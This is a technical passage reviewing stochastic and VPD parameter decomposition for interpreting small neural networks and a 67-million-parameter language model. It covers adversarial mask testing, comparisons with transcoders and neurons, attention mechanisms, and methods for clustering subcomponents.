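The six subcomponents form two plausible pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. The six alone also predict "her" on the prompt "The lady lost her crown". They do not suppress other pathways that favour different words, but a researcher who tested them only with random masks would conclude that they were a nearly complete explanation. Random masks leave all of the other pathways partly present, whereas the search can keep the ones that compete with "her" and remove whatever suppresses them.

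Because there was only one prompt, the search could not share masks across inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues instead restricted it to the subcomponents that had some importance on the original prompt, and drew random masks for the rest. The drop to below 0.0005 therefore did not require the search to exploit noise in the thousands of other subcomponents.

The researchers also argue that sets found without adversarial masks must be unfaithful because they often predict the right word better than the target model does. This argument is weaker, because the set of 150 also does this, giving the right word a probability of 1.000 when the importances serve as masks. The set's greater robustness is better evidence for it, but the probability it gives the right word still falls from 0.586 to 0.443 under adversarial masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some of the relevant computation.

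They believe the same problem affects much of the research on finding small subnetworks, which usually tests one set of removals or a random sample of them. Their examples come from one small model, so they show how such a method can fail but don't measure how often published subnetworks fail.

### How much robustness is enough

Interference is also the reason Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make a related argument about adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a network. They argue that superposition may be a major cause of this vulnerability, or even the main one. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed the robustness, and training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. VPD can't change the target model's superposition,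 because it keeps that model fixed. If some of the interference is part of the target model, no decomposition can remove it.

This is a good reason not to demand zero error, but it may not explain the high figures in the table. The evaluation shared masks across 128 texts to stop the search from fitting noise on each one. In the example with 10,000 subcomponents, sharing reduced the damage from independent noise from 5 to about 0.35. Real interference may be less independent, and nonlinear layers could amplify it, so noise could still account for part of the divergence. Some unimportant subcomponents may also cancel each other and belong to one component, in which case ablating them separately is stricter than necessary. The remaining possibility is that the decomposition is wrong. Applying the masks found on one batch to new texts would help distinguish noise from a systematic fault, because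 masks fitted to noise should do much less damage on the new texts, while masks that exploit a fault should do about as much.

Bushnaq and colleagues' suggestion to consider only realistic ablations makes sense when a person removes a few subcomponents because of what they do. It is less convincing when an optimiser chooses the ablations, since it may find combinations that a person would never try. The search for a small set that predicts "her" was an optimisation of this kind, and it produced a misleading explanation even though it was not designed to cause damage.

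How robust a decomposition must be therefore depends on its use, and at present the researcher who runs it decides. Combining explanations of different inputs, for example, requires the network to work on one input while the subcomponents important for another are also present. In the language model, an average of about 205 subcomponents have some importance at each token, so combining two tokens' explanations leaves at most about 410 fully on and removes thousands. Random masks almost never resemble this, and a worst-case search may never test it either. Researchers could test such combinations directly. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which future searches would concentrate on sums of subcomponents that are important on other inputs. They say it is unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations.

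### What this means for earlier SPD results

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, no earlier application of SPD measured the error under adversarial masks. Those applications include the toy models in the SPD paper and the two transformers that Christensen and Smith decomposed. The results show that the decompositions work under typical masks, but not that they meet SPD's definition of causal importance. The decompositions aren't necessarily wrong, though some are much more likely than others to fail an adversarial test.

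Random ablations are probably a strong enough test for the superposition networks. In an ideal decomposition of the pentagon network, when one feature is on, the other columns of the first matrix receive an input of zero, so their masks have no effect. In the final matrix, lowering the other masks only shrinks interference that the bias and the ReLU already remove. No permitted combination of masks changes the output, so even a perfect search for one that does would fail. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that training on random masks alone is enough in many toy settings.

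The 100-function network is somewhat more vulnerable to a search for damaging ablations. When one function is in use, the other 99 subcomponents of the input matrix are unimportant, and any small responses they still have could add up. The search can change much less in the output matrix, because most of that matrix's 50 subcomponents have high importance whenever a feature is on.

Christensen and Smith's decomposition of GPT-2 small is the most at risk, because it was trained on only two sentences and treats hundreds of subcomponents in each matrix as unimportant. Their count of 96 active subcomponents could therefore be far too low, as the count of six was for "her". Their edits to the athletes' sports do not depend on that count, because they edited the original model.

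Researchers could check all these decompositions without retraining them. The search needs only the target model, the finished subcomponents and the network that predicts their importance. On the toy models, it would take very little computation.

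## Results on a whole small language model

Because VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, learned importances and random masks, its decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model is the best evidence so far on whether SPD's approach works outside toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for damaging masks and a penalty on subcomponents that are important on many inputs, and they replaced the predictor.

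VPD replaces SPD's separate small predictors with one shared transformer. For each token, this transformer receives the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices, a total of 27,648 numbers. The causal importances it predicts can therefore depend on activations in later layers and at later tokens.

### The model and its subcomponents

The target model has four layers, each with six attention heads and an MLP of 3,072 neurons. Every layer reads from and adds to a running list of 768 activations per token, called the residual stream. About 39 million of the parameters form the table that turns tokens into activations and, at the end, activations into token probabilities. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed only the other 28 million parameters. They had trained the model on part of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code.

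Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 ended up alive, defined here as having an average importance above one in a million. On an average token, 205 have an importance above zero. That is eight or nine per matrix, for matrices with a rank of up to 768.

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Important per token | Share of alive ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
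| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

Each layer has 9,728 subcomponents available, but the layers use very different numbers of them. The first layer has the most alive subcomponents and uses each one rarely, perhaps because it receives little beyond the identity of each token and so reacts to particular words. The fourth layer accounts for almost half of the important subcomponents on a typical token. No later layer can suppress its output, which may be why more of its small effects matter.

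### What the masked model loses

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposed model with several kinds of masks and measured how well it predicted text. They used the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 6.7%. All the masked runs leave out Δ, the remainder that the subcomponents do not cover.

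| Masks | Loss | Typical probability of the next token | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (target model) | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All equal to 1 | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Random | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| 1 if importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Importances as masks | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
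| 1 if importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

The last column compares the masked model with earlier stages of the target model's training. With only the important subcomponents left, the masked model predicts text about as well as the target model did after 11.8% of its training, or roughly 11,800 of 100,000 steps.

This measure penalizes small errors heavily, because the loss falls very slowly late in training. A rise of only 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to removing 18% of the compute. But the percentages may also overstate the decomposition's quality, because the target model's learning rate was still high after 11,800 steps. A training run planned to end there would have lowered the learning rate sooner and probably reached a loss of 2.94 with less compute.

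Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published figure of this kind. It comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a model's activations using a few active units from a very large set. Researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-unit sparse autoencoder and recovered 10% of the compute. VPD recovers 8% to 27% while replacing every layer, but its target model is tiny compared with GPT-4, and the comparison assumes that both models were trained with similar efficiency.

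Removing the subcomponents with zero importance raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they do something that the 205 important ones don't. Random masks do less damage because they leave about half of the unimportant subcomponents in place. An explanation built only from the important subcomponents therefore describes a noticeably weaker model, and it could miss whatever the target model learned in the last 88% of its training.

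Dropping the subcomponents with importances between 0 and 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, so these do very little. Dropping those between 0.1 and 0.5 adds another 0.07.

### Fewer pieces for the same accuracy

The main alternative to VPD for an MLP is a transcoder, which imitates the layer with many sparsely active units. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds on the same target model. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while each unit in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of several MLPs. The researchers then replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose.

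Pieces are hard to count fairly, because a cross-layer unit can replace several others and VPD needs subcomponents in two matrices to cover one MLP. The researchers therefore counted in three ways: active pieces per module, active pieces per reconstructed MLP output, and numbers stored in all the active pieces. VPD had the lower loss for a given count under all three.

However, the two methods had different training objectives. VPD trains on the model's final output, which the comparison also measures, whereas transcoders normally train to reproduce each MLP's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues retrained the transcoders on the model's final output, VPD no longer outperformed them.

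The retrained transcoders had a different weakness. Researchers can test transcoders in three settings: replacing one MLP at a time, replacing several and giving each transcoder the original model's activations, or replacing several and giving each transcoder activations that contain the errors of earlier ones. A transcoder that behaved just like its MLP would do about equally well in all three.

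| Training | Rise in loss in the same setting | Rise in loss in another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (errors passed on) |
| Per-layer transcoders, errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (original activations) |
| Per-layer transcoders, one at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four replaced) |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

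The transcoders trained with errors passed on learn to correct one another's mistakes, which the real MLPs never have to do. When those mistakes are absent, the corrections introduce errors. VPD's subcomponents are less able to do this because they must add up to the original weights and pass through the original neurons.

VPD's stability may also come partly from its training, which masks random subsets of the matrices at every step and so includes conditions like those in all three tests. Transcoders trained on a random mixture of the three settings would make a fairer comparison. The VPD figures are also hard to reconcile with the earlier table, where the same masking rule caused a degradation of only 0.23 when applied to all 24 matrices. Masking only the MLPs should do less damage than that, but here it does more.

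### Whether the subcomponents make sense to a reader

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to compare how coherent the pieces are. A language model judge receives several text examples on which a piece is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The test is easier if the examples on which the piece is active have something obvious in common.

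VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than those trained on the final output. This holds only if a subcomponent counts as active when its importance is above 0.1. With a threshold of zero, the scores were much lower. The higher threshold is reasonable, since importances below 0.1 hardly affect the loss, but it means that many of the 205 subcomponents on a typical token are there for no apparent reason.

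The test measures whether the inputs share a theme, but not how the subcomponent affects the output. The theme may also be unrelated to the text's meaning. For example, two query subcomponents in the second layer tend to be active just after the first token of a text, whatever the text is about. The language model that labeled the subcomponents missed this pattern.

### Feature splitting, measured

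Bushnaq and colleagues used the language model to directly test the earlier argument that random masks prevent feature splitting. They ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and counted those that were active at least once per million tokens.

The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, and accuracy and the number of important subcomponents per token stayed about the same. Transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 units used nearly all their units. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split mechanisms just because more subcomponents are available. However, the original run has 9,972 alive subcomponents by the earlier definition, and the stated definitions don't explain why this count is higher. Any subcomponent with an average importance above one in a million should also be active at least that often, so the second count should be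 larger.

In a second test, the researchers looked for splitting in the directions themselves by comparing small and large versions of each method. They measured how often a piece in the small version had more than one close match in the large version, defined as a cosine above 0.5 between output directions. They found this for 57.0% of units in the small per-layer transcoder but only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run.

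The 2.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD runs don't resemble each other much, and if most subcomponents have no close match in another run, few can have two. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the average cosine between a subcomponent's output direction and its best match in another run was 0.48. The average was 0.52 for input directions and 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices. Among transcoders trained in the usual way, per-layer ones scored 0.81 and cross-layer ones scored 0.61.

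Low agreement between seeds is a problem for anyone hoping to find the network's one true set of mechanisms, but the researchers doubt that such a set exists. They think it quite possible that many different decompositions are equally faithful to the network, and they consider faithfulness more important than consistency. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.44 and 0.35, no more consistent than VPD, so the training goal may be part of the cause of the low agreement.

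### One behaviour across several attention heads

Transcoders replace MLPs, and researchers have found it hard to extend them to attention layers. VPD decomposes the attention matrices in the same way as the MLP matrices. Each query matrix in this model outputs 768 numbers, which the model splits into six queries of 128, one for each head. A rank-one subcomponent therefore reads one direction from the residual stream and can write to the queries of all six heads.

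Apart from what Δ adds, a head's attention score is the sum of contributions from every pair of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The second layer has 15 alive query subcomponents and 48 alive key subcomponents, giving 720 pairs. Each contribution is the product of the two subcomponents' responses and the overlap of their output directions in that head. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so this overlap also depends on how far apart the tokens are. For example, if the responses are 3 and 2, and the overlap is 0.5 for neighbouring tokens and 0.1 at a distance of ten, the pair adds 3 to the score of the previous token and 0.6 to the score of the token ten places back, before the usual scaling.

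Many language models have a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. In this model, one head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on that token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to a single pair, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329. The two overlap most at short distances, both in this head and in several others. Removing the pair's contribution from the attention scores sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating query subcomponent 316 had a similar effect, while ablating any other query subcomponent made almost no difference.

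Both subcomponents are important on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%) and have the largest weights in their matrices, so removing one of them should have a large effect. The better evidence is that the effect is specific to nearby tokens and appears in several heads. A researcher studying the heads one by one would have found the strongest instance but could have missed that the others share its mechanism.

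The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. So one behaviour can span several heads, each of which can also take part in other behaviours.

### Closing a bracket

Researchers can also use subcomponents to trace a prediction through the whole model. After the text "< u , v", the target model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that supports this prediction and found a set of 158, many of which are specialised for brackets and similar marks.

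Two MLP subcomponents, one in the third layer and one in the fourth, contribute most directly to the answer. Ablating the first in the target model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.243, ablating the second lowers it to 0.158, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. The model then gives higher probability to other closing marks, such as ")". It still has the information that a bracket is open, but no longer has the information about which kind.

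That information reaches the last token through attention in two stages. The second layer copies some of it forward, partly through the previous-token pair. This helps trigger a more specific third-layer query that matches keys for opening brackets. Without the third layer's attention output at the last token, the probability of ">" falls to 0.02 and that of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279.

The graphs that guided this analysis show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not what function connects them, so a graph alone isn't enough to compute the output. The graphs also rely on gradients, so they share the weaknesses that led SPD to drop gradients as a way of choosing components. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The ablations are more reliable evidence here because they change the target model itself.

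### Rewriting the emoticons

If a subcomponent holds one mechanism, changing it should change only one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They wanted the model to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o".

The subcomponent is a matrix uvᵀ, and it responds to emoticons through its input direction v. The researchers kept v and replaced the output direction u with one that favours the token "o":

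W′ = W − (u + α û)vᵀ

Here û is the direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The first part of the bracket removes the old subcomponent, and the second adds the new one. The second part has a minus sign to cancel the negative sign of this subcomponent's response to emoticons.

The manual edit worked, with some side effects on other text. For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adaptations (LoRAs), which are small additions to a weight matrix, to produce the same behaviour while changing as little else as possible. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the tokens around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

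Ordinary training therefore beat the manual edit once there was enough data. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model has a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The manual edit needed no labelled examples, which could matter where labels are hard to get, but the decomposition behind it required training on billions of tokens. The LoRAs also depended on the decomposition, since the researchers used the subcomponent's importance to find the emoticons in their training examples.

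### SimpleStories, and the lack of larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues state that nobody had applied SPD to a full language model before their work. But when discussing feature splitting, they report the same result for every model they had decomposed "with either VPD or SPD", and their examples include a small language model trained on the SimpleStories dataset.

These statements are consistent if the first refers to published applications. The group probably did run SPD on a complete small model, but released no results that would let others judge it. The VPD paper comes with a decomposition of a two-layer SimpleStories model. Its subcomponents and graphs were cleaner than those of the four-layer model, as one might expect with much narrower text.

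As of early December 2026, the 67-million-parameter model appeared to be the largest complete language model that anyone had decomposed with either method. Bushnaq and colleagues say that decomposing larger models will probably require better searches for damaging masks and better predictors.

### Whether the neurons were readable all along

Parameter decomposition starts from the view that neurons are poor units of study. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers challenged that view, including some at Goodfire, where VPD comes from. If neurons are already interpretable, there may be little reason to train a decomposition.

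In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% have two related ones. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

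The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied. From the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which made the task fairly easy. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

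Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add when they fire instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and on one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In *Part 2*, they report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

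Some of VPD's own results support the challenge. Each neuron already corresponds to one rank-one piece in each of its MLP's two matrices, given by its input weights in one and its output weights in the other. These pieces add up exactly to the original matrices, so VPD could have returned the neurons if they were the best units. In the second layer, which has 3,072 neurons, it found only 462 alive subcomponents across both MLP matrices. Linsefors (2026), a co-author of the VPD paper, cites the small number of alive MLP subcomponents in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* as one reason to think that models compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons.

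The count may also be low because VPD failed to recover some rare mechanisms. VPD ignores effects that are too small to outweigh its penalty on importance, and the masked model is clearly worse than the original. The count doesn't show that the neurons are the right units. With so few subcomponents in the second layer, either many neurons there hardly matter or the subcomponents combine several neurons each.

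The evidence for neurons also has gaps. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, the full account of a single prediction gets longer as the models grow. Removing all the weak activations together also tests only one of many possible combinations of removals, and that kind of test proved far too lenient in VPD. The risk of a misleading result is smaller for neurons, since nobody trained them to pass the test.

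Attention is the strongest reason to keep a trained decomposition. Four of the six matrices in each layer of the small model belong to attention, which has no neurons, and in the second layer they contain 386 of the 848 alive subcomponents. Attention's natural units are heads, but the previous-token behaviour is spread across several of them. Researchers could use a neuron-based method to find what an MLP adds at one token, but it would not explain why attention brought in information from another.

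Connections between units are a further difficulty. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even perfectly interpretable units would have to pass information through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all separate. Some units would then appear to have strong connections that do nothing useful. Importances help by identifying which parts of the weights matter on a given input, but they don't yet show how those parts interact.

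A fairly small experiment could test whether VPD's trained subcomponents give a shorter description of the MLPs' computation than neurons do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders but not with the target model's neurons. Researchers could keep only the strongest neurons on each token of the same 67-million-parameter model and count how many they need to match VPD's loss.

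## Which subcomponents belong to one mechanism

A mechanism needs more than one subcomponent if it has rank greater than one or spans several layers. The number of subcomponents therefore doesn't tell us the number of mechanisms, and someone has to decide which subcomponents belong together. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed grouping subcomponents that tend to be causally important on the same inputs. If two subcomponents are causally important on exactly the same inputs, treating them as one shortens the description without losing anything.

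The stochastic parameter decomposition paper groups the toy models' subcomponents by eye. For the 100-function networks, it switches on one feature at a time and plots the importances in each matrix as a grid, with a row for each feature and a column for each subcomponent. It then reorders the columns by going through the features and giving each one the remaining subcomponent with the highest importance for it. The grids show a clean diagonal for the input matrices and a solid block for the output matrices. A real language model has no list of features to switch on, and nobody knows in advance which groups to expect.

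### Why one piece of a block means little

Write the sum of the subcomponents as W = UVᵀ, where the columns of U are the output directions and the columns of V are the input directions. For any invertible matrix R,

UVᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ),

so the columns of UR and the rows of R⁻¹Vᵀ give another set of rank-one pieces with the same sum. If every input needs all the pieces, all their masks are 1, and no term in SPD's training objective distinguishes one set from another. For a block of rank 50, R has 2,500 entries. Fifty degrees of freedom only rescale the two vectors within a piece, which leaves a 2,450-dimensional family of equally good answers. Training ends up at one of them, depending on its random starting values.

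Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the pieces of the output block look noisy for this reason, and that this does no harm because the pieces are always important together. But it is a problem for anyone who tries to interpret them separately. Two runs can find exactly the same block and share no pieces, so comparing them piece by piece would make them look inconsistent. This may explain some of the low agreement between random seeds in the language model.

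### Several mechanisms in one piece

The opposite problem is that one rank-one piece can hold several unrelated mechanisms. The online post *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a network in which this can happen. Each layer consists of blocks of neurons, and each input comes with a code that identifies a source block and a target block. The target's code applies a large negative bias to every other block in the next layer, which silences them. The signal then passes back and forth between the two blocks. Each pair of blocks has its own connecting weights, so a few blocks can hold many circuits. Exactly one circuit runs on each input, without interference from the others.

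Bushnaq and colleagues use a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits fall into groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons. Suppose each shared set of neurons is a single neuron. Then the eight circuits that start from source neuron 1 occupy eight entries in one column of the weight matrix. Each entry by itself is a rank-one matrix, and so is the whole column.

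The matrix can therefore have 64 pieces or only eight. If an input uses the circuit from source 1 to target 3, the 64-piece version needs only the piece for that connection, because the other seven pieces in the column write to silenced neurons. The eight-piece version needs only the piece for column 1. One piece is important in both cases, so the minimality penalty does not favor separating the circuits. The merged piece would be active on eight unrelated kinds of input, and clustering could not separate the circuits afterwards because it only joins pieces.

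The mergers that Bushnaq and colleagues noticed in real decompositions usually joined only two roles, one for each sign of the activation. They used a language model to label the subcomponents and warned it about these mergers in the prompt.

### The penalty on frequent use

VPD discourages such mergers with a second penalty, which charges more per use for subcomponents that are important on many tokens:

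(1/N) × Σ s × log₂(1 + s)

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, and the sum runs over all subcomponents. For each subcomponent, s is the sum of gᵖ over the batch. If every importance is 0 or 1, s is the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is important.

Suppose two circuits are each needed on 100 tokens and their weights sum to a rank-one matrix. The table omits the common factor 1/N. The last column is the minimality penalty plus half the frequency penalty, the ratio Bushnaq and colleagues used.

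| Case | Minimality | Frequency penalty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared tokens, one piece | 200 | 1,530 | 965 |
| No shared tokens, two pieces | 200 | 1,332 | 866 |
| 40 shared tokens, one piece | 160 | 1,173 | 746 |
| 40 shared tokens, two pieces | 200 | 1,332 | 866 |

If the circuits are never needed together, splitting the piece leaves the minimality penalty unchanged and lowers the frequency penalty, because log₂ 101 is about 1 less than log₂ 201. If both circuits are needed on 40 of the same tokens, keeping one piece gives a lower total penalty. The totals are about equal when the overlap is 18 tokens. In the ping pong network, splitting a piece into eight lowers the frequency penalty by almost 3 units per use.

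By itself, this penalty would also encourage feature splitting, which the masked runs have to prevent.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm largely by trial and error, but they also give an argument for it. Suppose someone stores each subcomponent with a limited number of digits. The rounding error does harm each time the network uses that subcomponent, so frequently used ones require more precision. If the harm grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more binary digit per number. The number of digits needed to store a subcomponent therefore grows with the logarithm of how often it is used. The researchers are not confident that this penalty is the best choice.

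In the online discussion of the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues conceded that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them on every token. Circuits that are used often, but not on every token, should be separable in theory unless they are always needed at the same time. A commenter had raised the issue because the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens.

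### Clustering by description length

To join pieces into components, the VPD paper introduces an explicit clustering method. It first rounds each importance to 0 or 1, with a default threshold of 0.01. A group counts as important on a token if any of its members does. The method then looks for the grouping with the lowest cost,

Σ sᵢ × (log₂ k + α × rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The criterion is minimum description length, the principle from which Braun and colleagues drew their three requirements. The term log₂ k is the number of bits needed to pick one group from a list of k. The term α × rᵢ is the cost of writing out the group's matrices for someone who doesn't have the list. The researcher chooses α.

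Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that log₂ k = 10, and α is 5. Two subcomponents, each important on 100 tokens, cost 200 × (10 + 5) = 3,000 when they are separate. If they share 90 tokens, the merged group is important on 110 tokens and costs 110 × (10 + 10) = 2,200, so merging pays. If they share only 10, it is important on 190 tokens and costs 3,800. In general, merging two equally common subcomponents lowers the cost if

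α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k) / 2,

where c is the share of one's tokens on which the other is also important. A researcher can use this formula to turn a desired overlap into a value of α. Here α = 5 corresponds to an overlap of one half.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group. At each step it ranks all possible mergers by their effect on the cost and picks one at random, strongly favoring those with the lowest cost. The lowest-cost merger has about an 18% chance of being picked, and the five lowest together have about a 63% chance. This randomness helps the algorithm avoid getting stuck with a poor grouping. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further mergers began to raise the cost. The printed formula for the cost of a merger reuses the symbol for tokens on which both groups are important, but the formula works only if the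 symbol means tokens on which at least one of them is important.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that subcomponents were usually interpretable without clustering, and they rarely used clusters. They did use one, for example, in their analysis of the closing bracket, where a value subcomponent in the second layer and two in the third belonged to a single component. All of that component's members were important mainly on left angle brackets. Because clusters were not a priority, they did not tune α carefully, and they say a better grouping may exist.

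More seriously, the method compares importances only at the same token. An attention mechanism typically needs a query subcomponent at one token and a key subcomponent at another. In the induction model that Christensen and Smith decomposed, the first layer's query works with the first layer's key, but the query was important at the token to be copied and the key at the token before. The second layer's key, which belongs to a different step, was also important at the token to be copied. Grouping subcomponents by joint activity at each token would therefore tend to put the first layer's query with the second layer's key.

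Similarly, one query subcomponent in the language model's second layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only after words like "it" or "there". It works with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there". Clustering would probably miss both pairs because the verb and the earlier word are different tokens. Even a method that compared across tokens could not fully represent both pairs if it put each subcomponent in exactly one group, because the pairs share a query subcomponent.

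Subcomponents that are important on nearly every token cause the reverse error. Any two of them are important on almost all the same tokens, so the criterion favours merging them even if they do unrelated things.

### Joint activity compared with gradients

Researchers could also group subcomponents by their effect on the output. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a 2026 experiment from Goodfire, Mayner tested whether this works better. He kept the decompositions fixed and changed only the similarity measure used for clustering. His main candidate, Fisher cosine, uses gradients to compare how subcomponents affect the output. He predicted that it would recover known mechanisms better than joint activity and at least match K-FAC, a gradient-based measure that also takes the parameters into account.

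The test used 20 published decompositions of the toy networks that compute many functions, 15 from SPD and five from VPD. For networks with several layers, subcomponents serving the same feature in different input matrices counted as one mechanism. Mayner gave the clustering step the true number of groups and scored the result with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. He also measured how well each similarity measure distinguished pairs of subcomponents in the same mechanism from other pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

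| Similarity measure | Match with known groups | Separation of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint activity, unrounded importances | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Joint activity, threshold 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| Joint activity, threshold 0.01 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.422 |
| Shuffled control | −0.001 | 0.501 |

Both predictions failed. Fisher cosine did no better than the shuffled control, and joint activity was almost perfect. The drop at a threshold of 0.01 could also affect the VPD clustering method, which uses that threshold by default, but Mayner did not test that method's algorithm.

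K-FAC separated right pairs from wrong ones well but still produced poor groups, probably because there are many more wrong pairs. A two-layer network with 100 functions has 200 input subcomponents, which form 100 right pairs and 19,800 wrong ones. With a separation score of 0.94, a typical right pair would rank below more than 1,100 wrong pairs.

These networks are an easy case for joint activity because any two features are rarely on together. On a separate set of 27 artificial decompositions, where the importances carried no information about the groups, Fisher cosine scored 0.36 and joint activity scored about zero. Fisher cosine is predictably weaker when mechanisms have independent triggers but the same effect on the output. When Mayner constructed such mechanisms, joint activity beat it by 0.48.

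Mayner also tried to repeat the comparison on the 67-million-parameter language model. His original plan required test texts from separate documents, but the dataset had no document labels, so he committed to an amended plan before looking at any test results. With 1,024 groups, he measured how much the model's predictions changed when he kept only some of the groups. Grouping by joint activity changed the predictions less than grouping by K-FAC, Fisher cosine or a third gradient-based measure called tangent-field.

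The difference was also large on single predictions. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the groups selected by joint activity lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2. Keeping only those groups reversed 99.9% of the drop caused by turning everything off. Removing the groups selected by K-FAC lowered the log-probability by 1.8, and keeping only them reversed 0.1% of the drop.

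However, removing the groups based on joint activity also disrupted predictions on unrelated text more. If these groups contain subcomponents that the model needs almost everywhere, removing them would damage nearly any prediction, including the one being tested. The restoration result is harder to explain this way, but it could also depend on such general-purpose subcomponents. Joint activity is the best-supported basis for clustering so far, though the language model has no known groups to check it against.

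### Whether the groups are mechanisms

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call components a network's mechanisms if they meet the requirements of weight faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. By that definition, a group of subcomponents has to meet the requirements as a unit. But SPD and VPD apply their penalties to subcomponents before they are grouped, and this affects which groups are possible.

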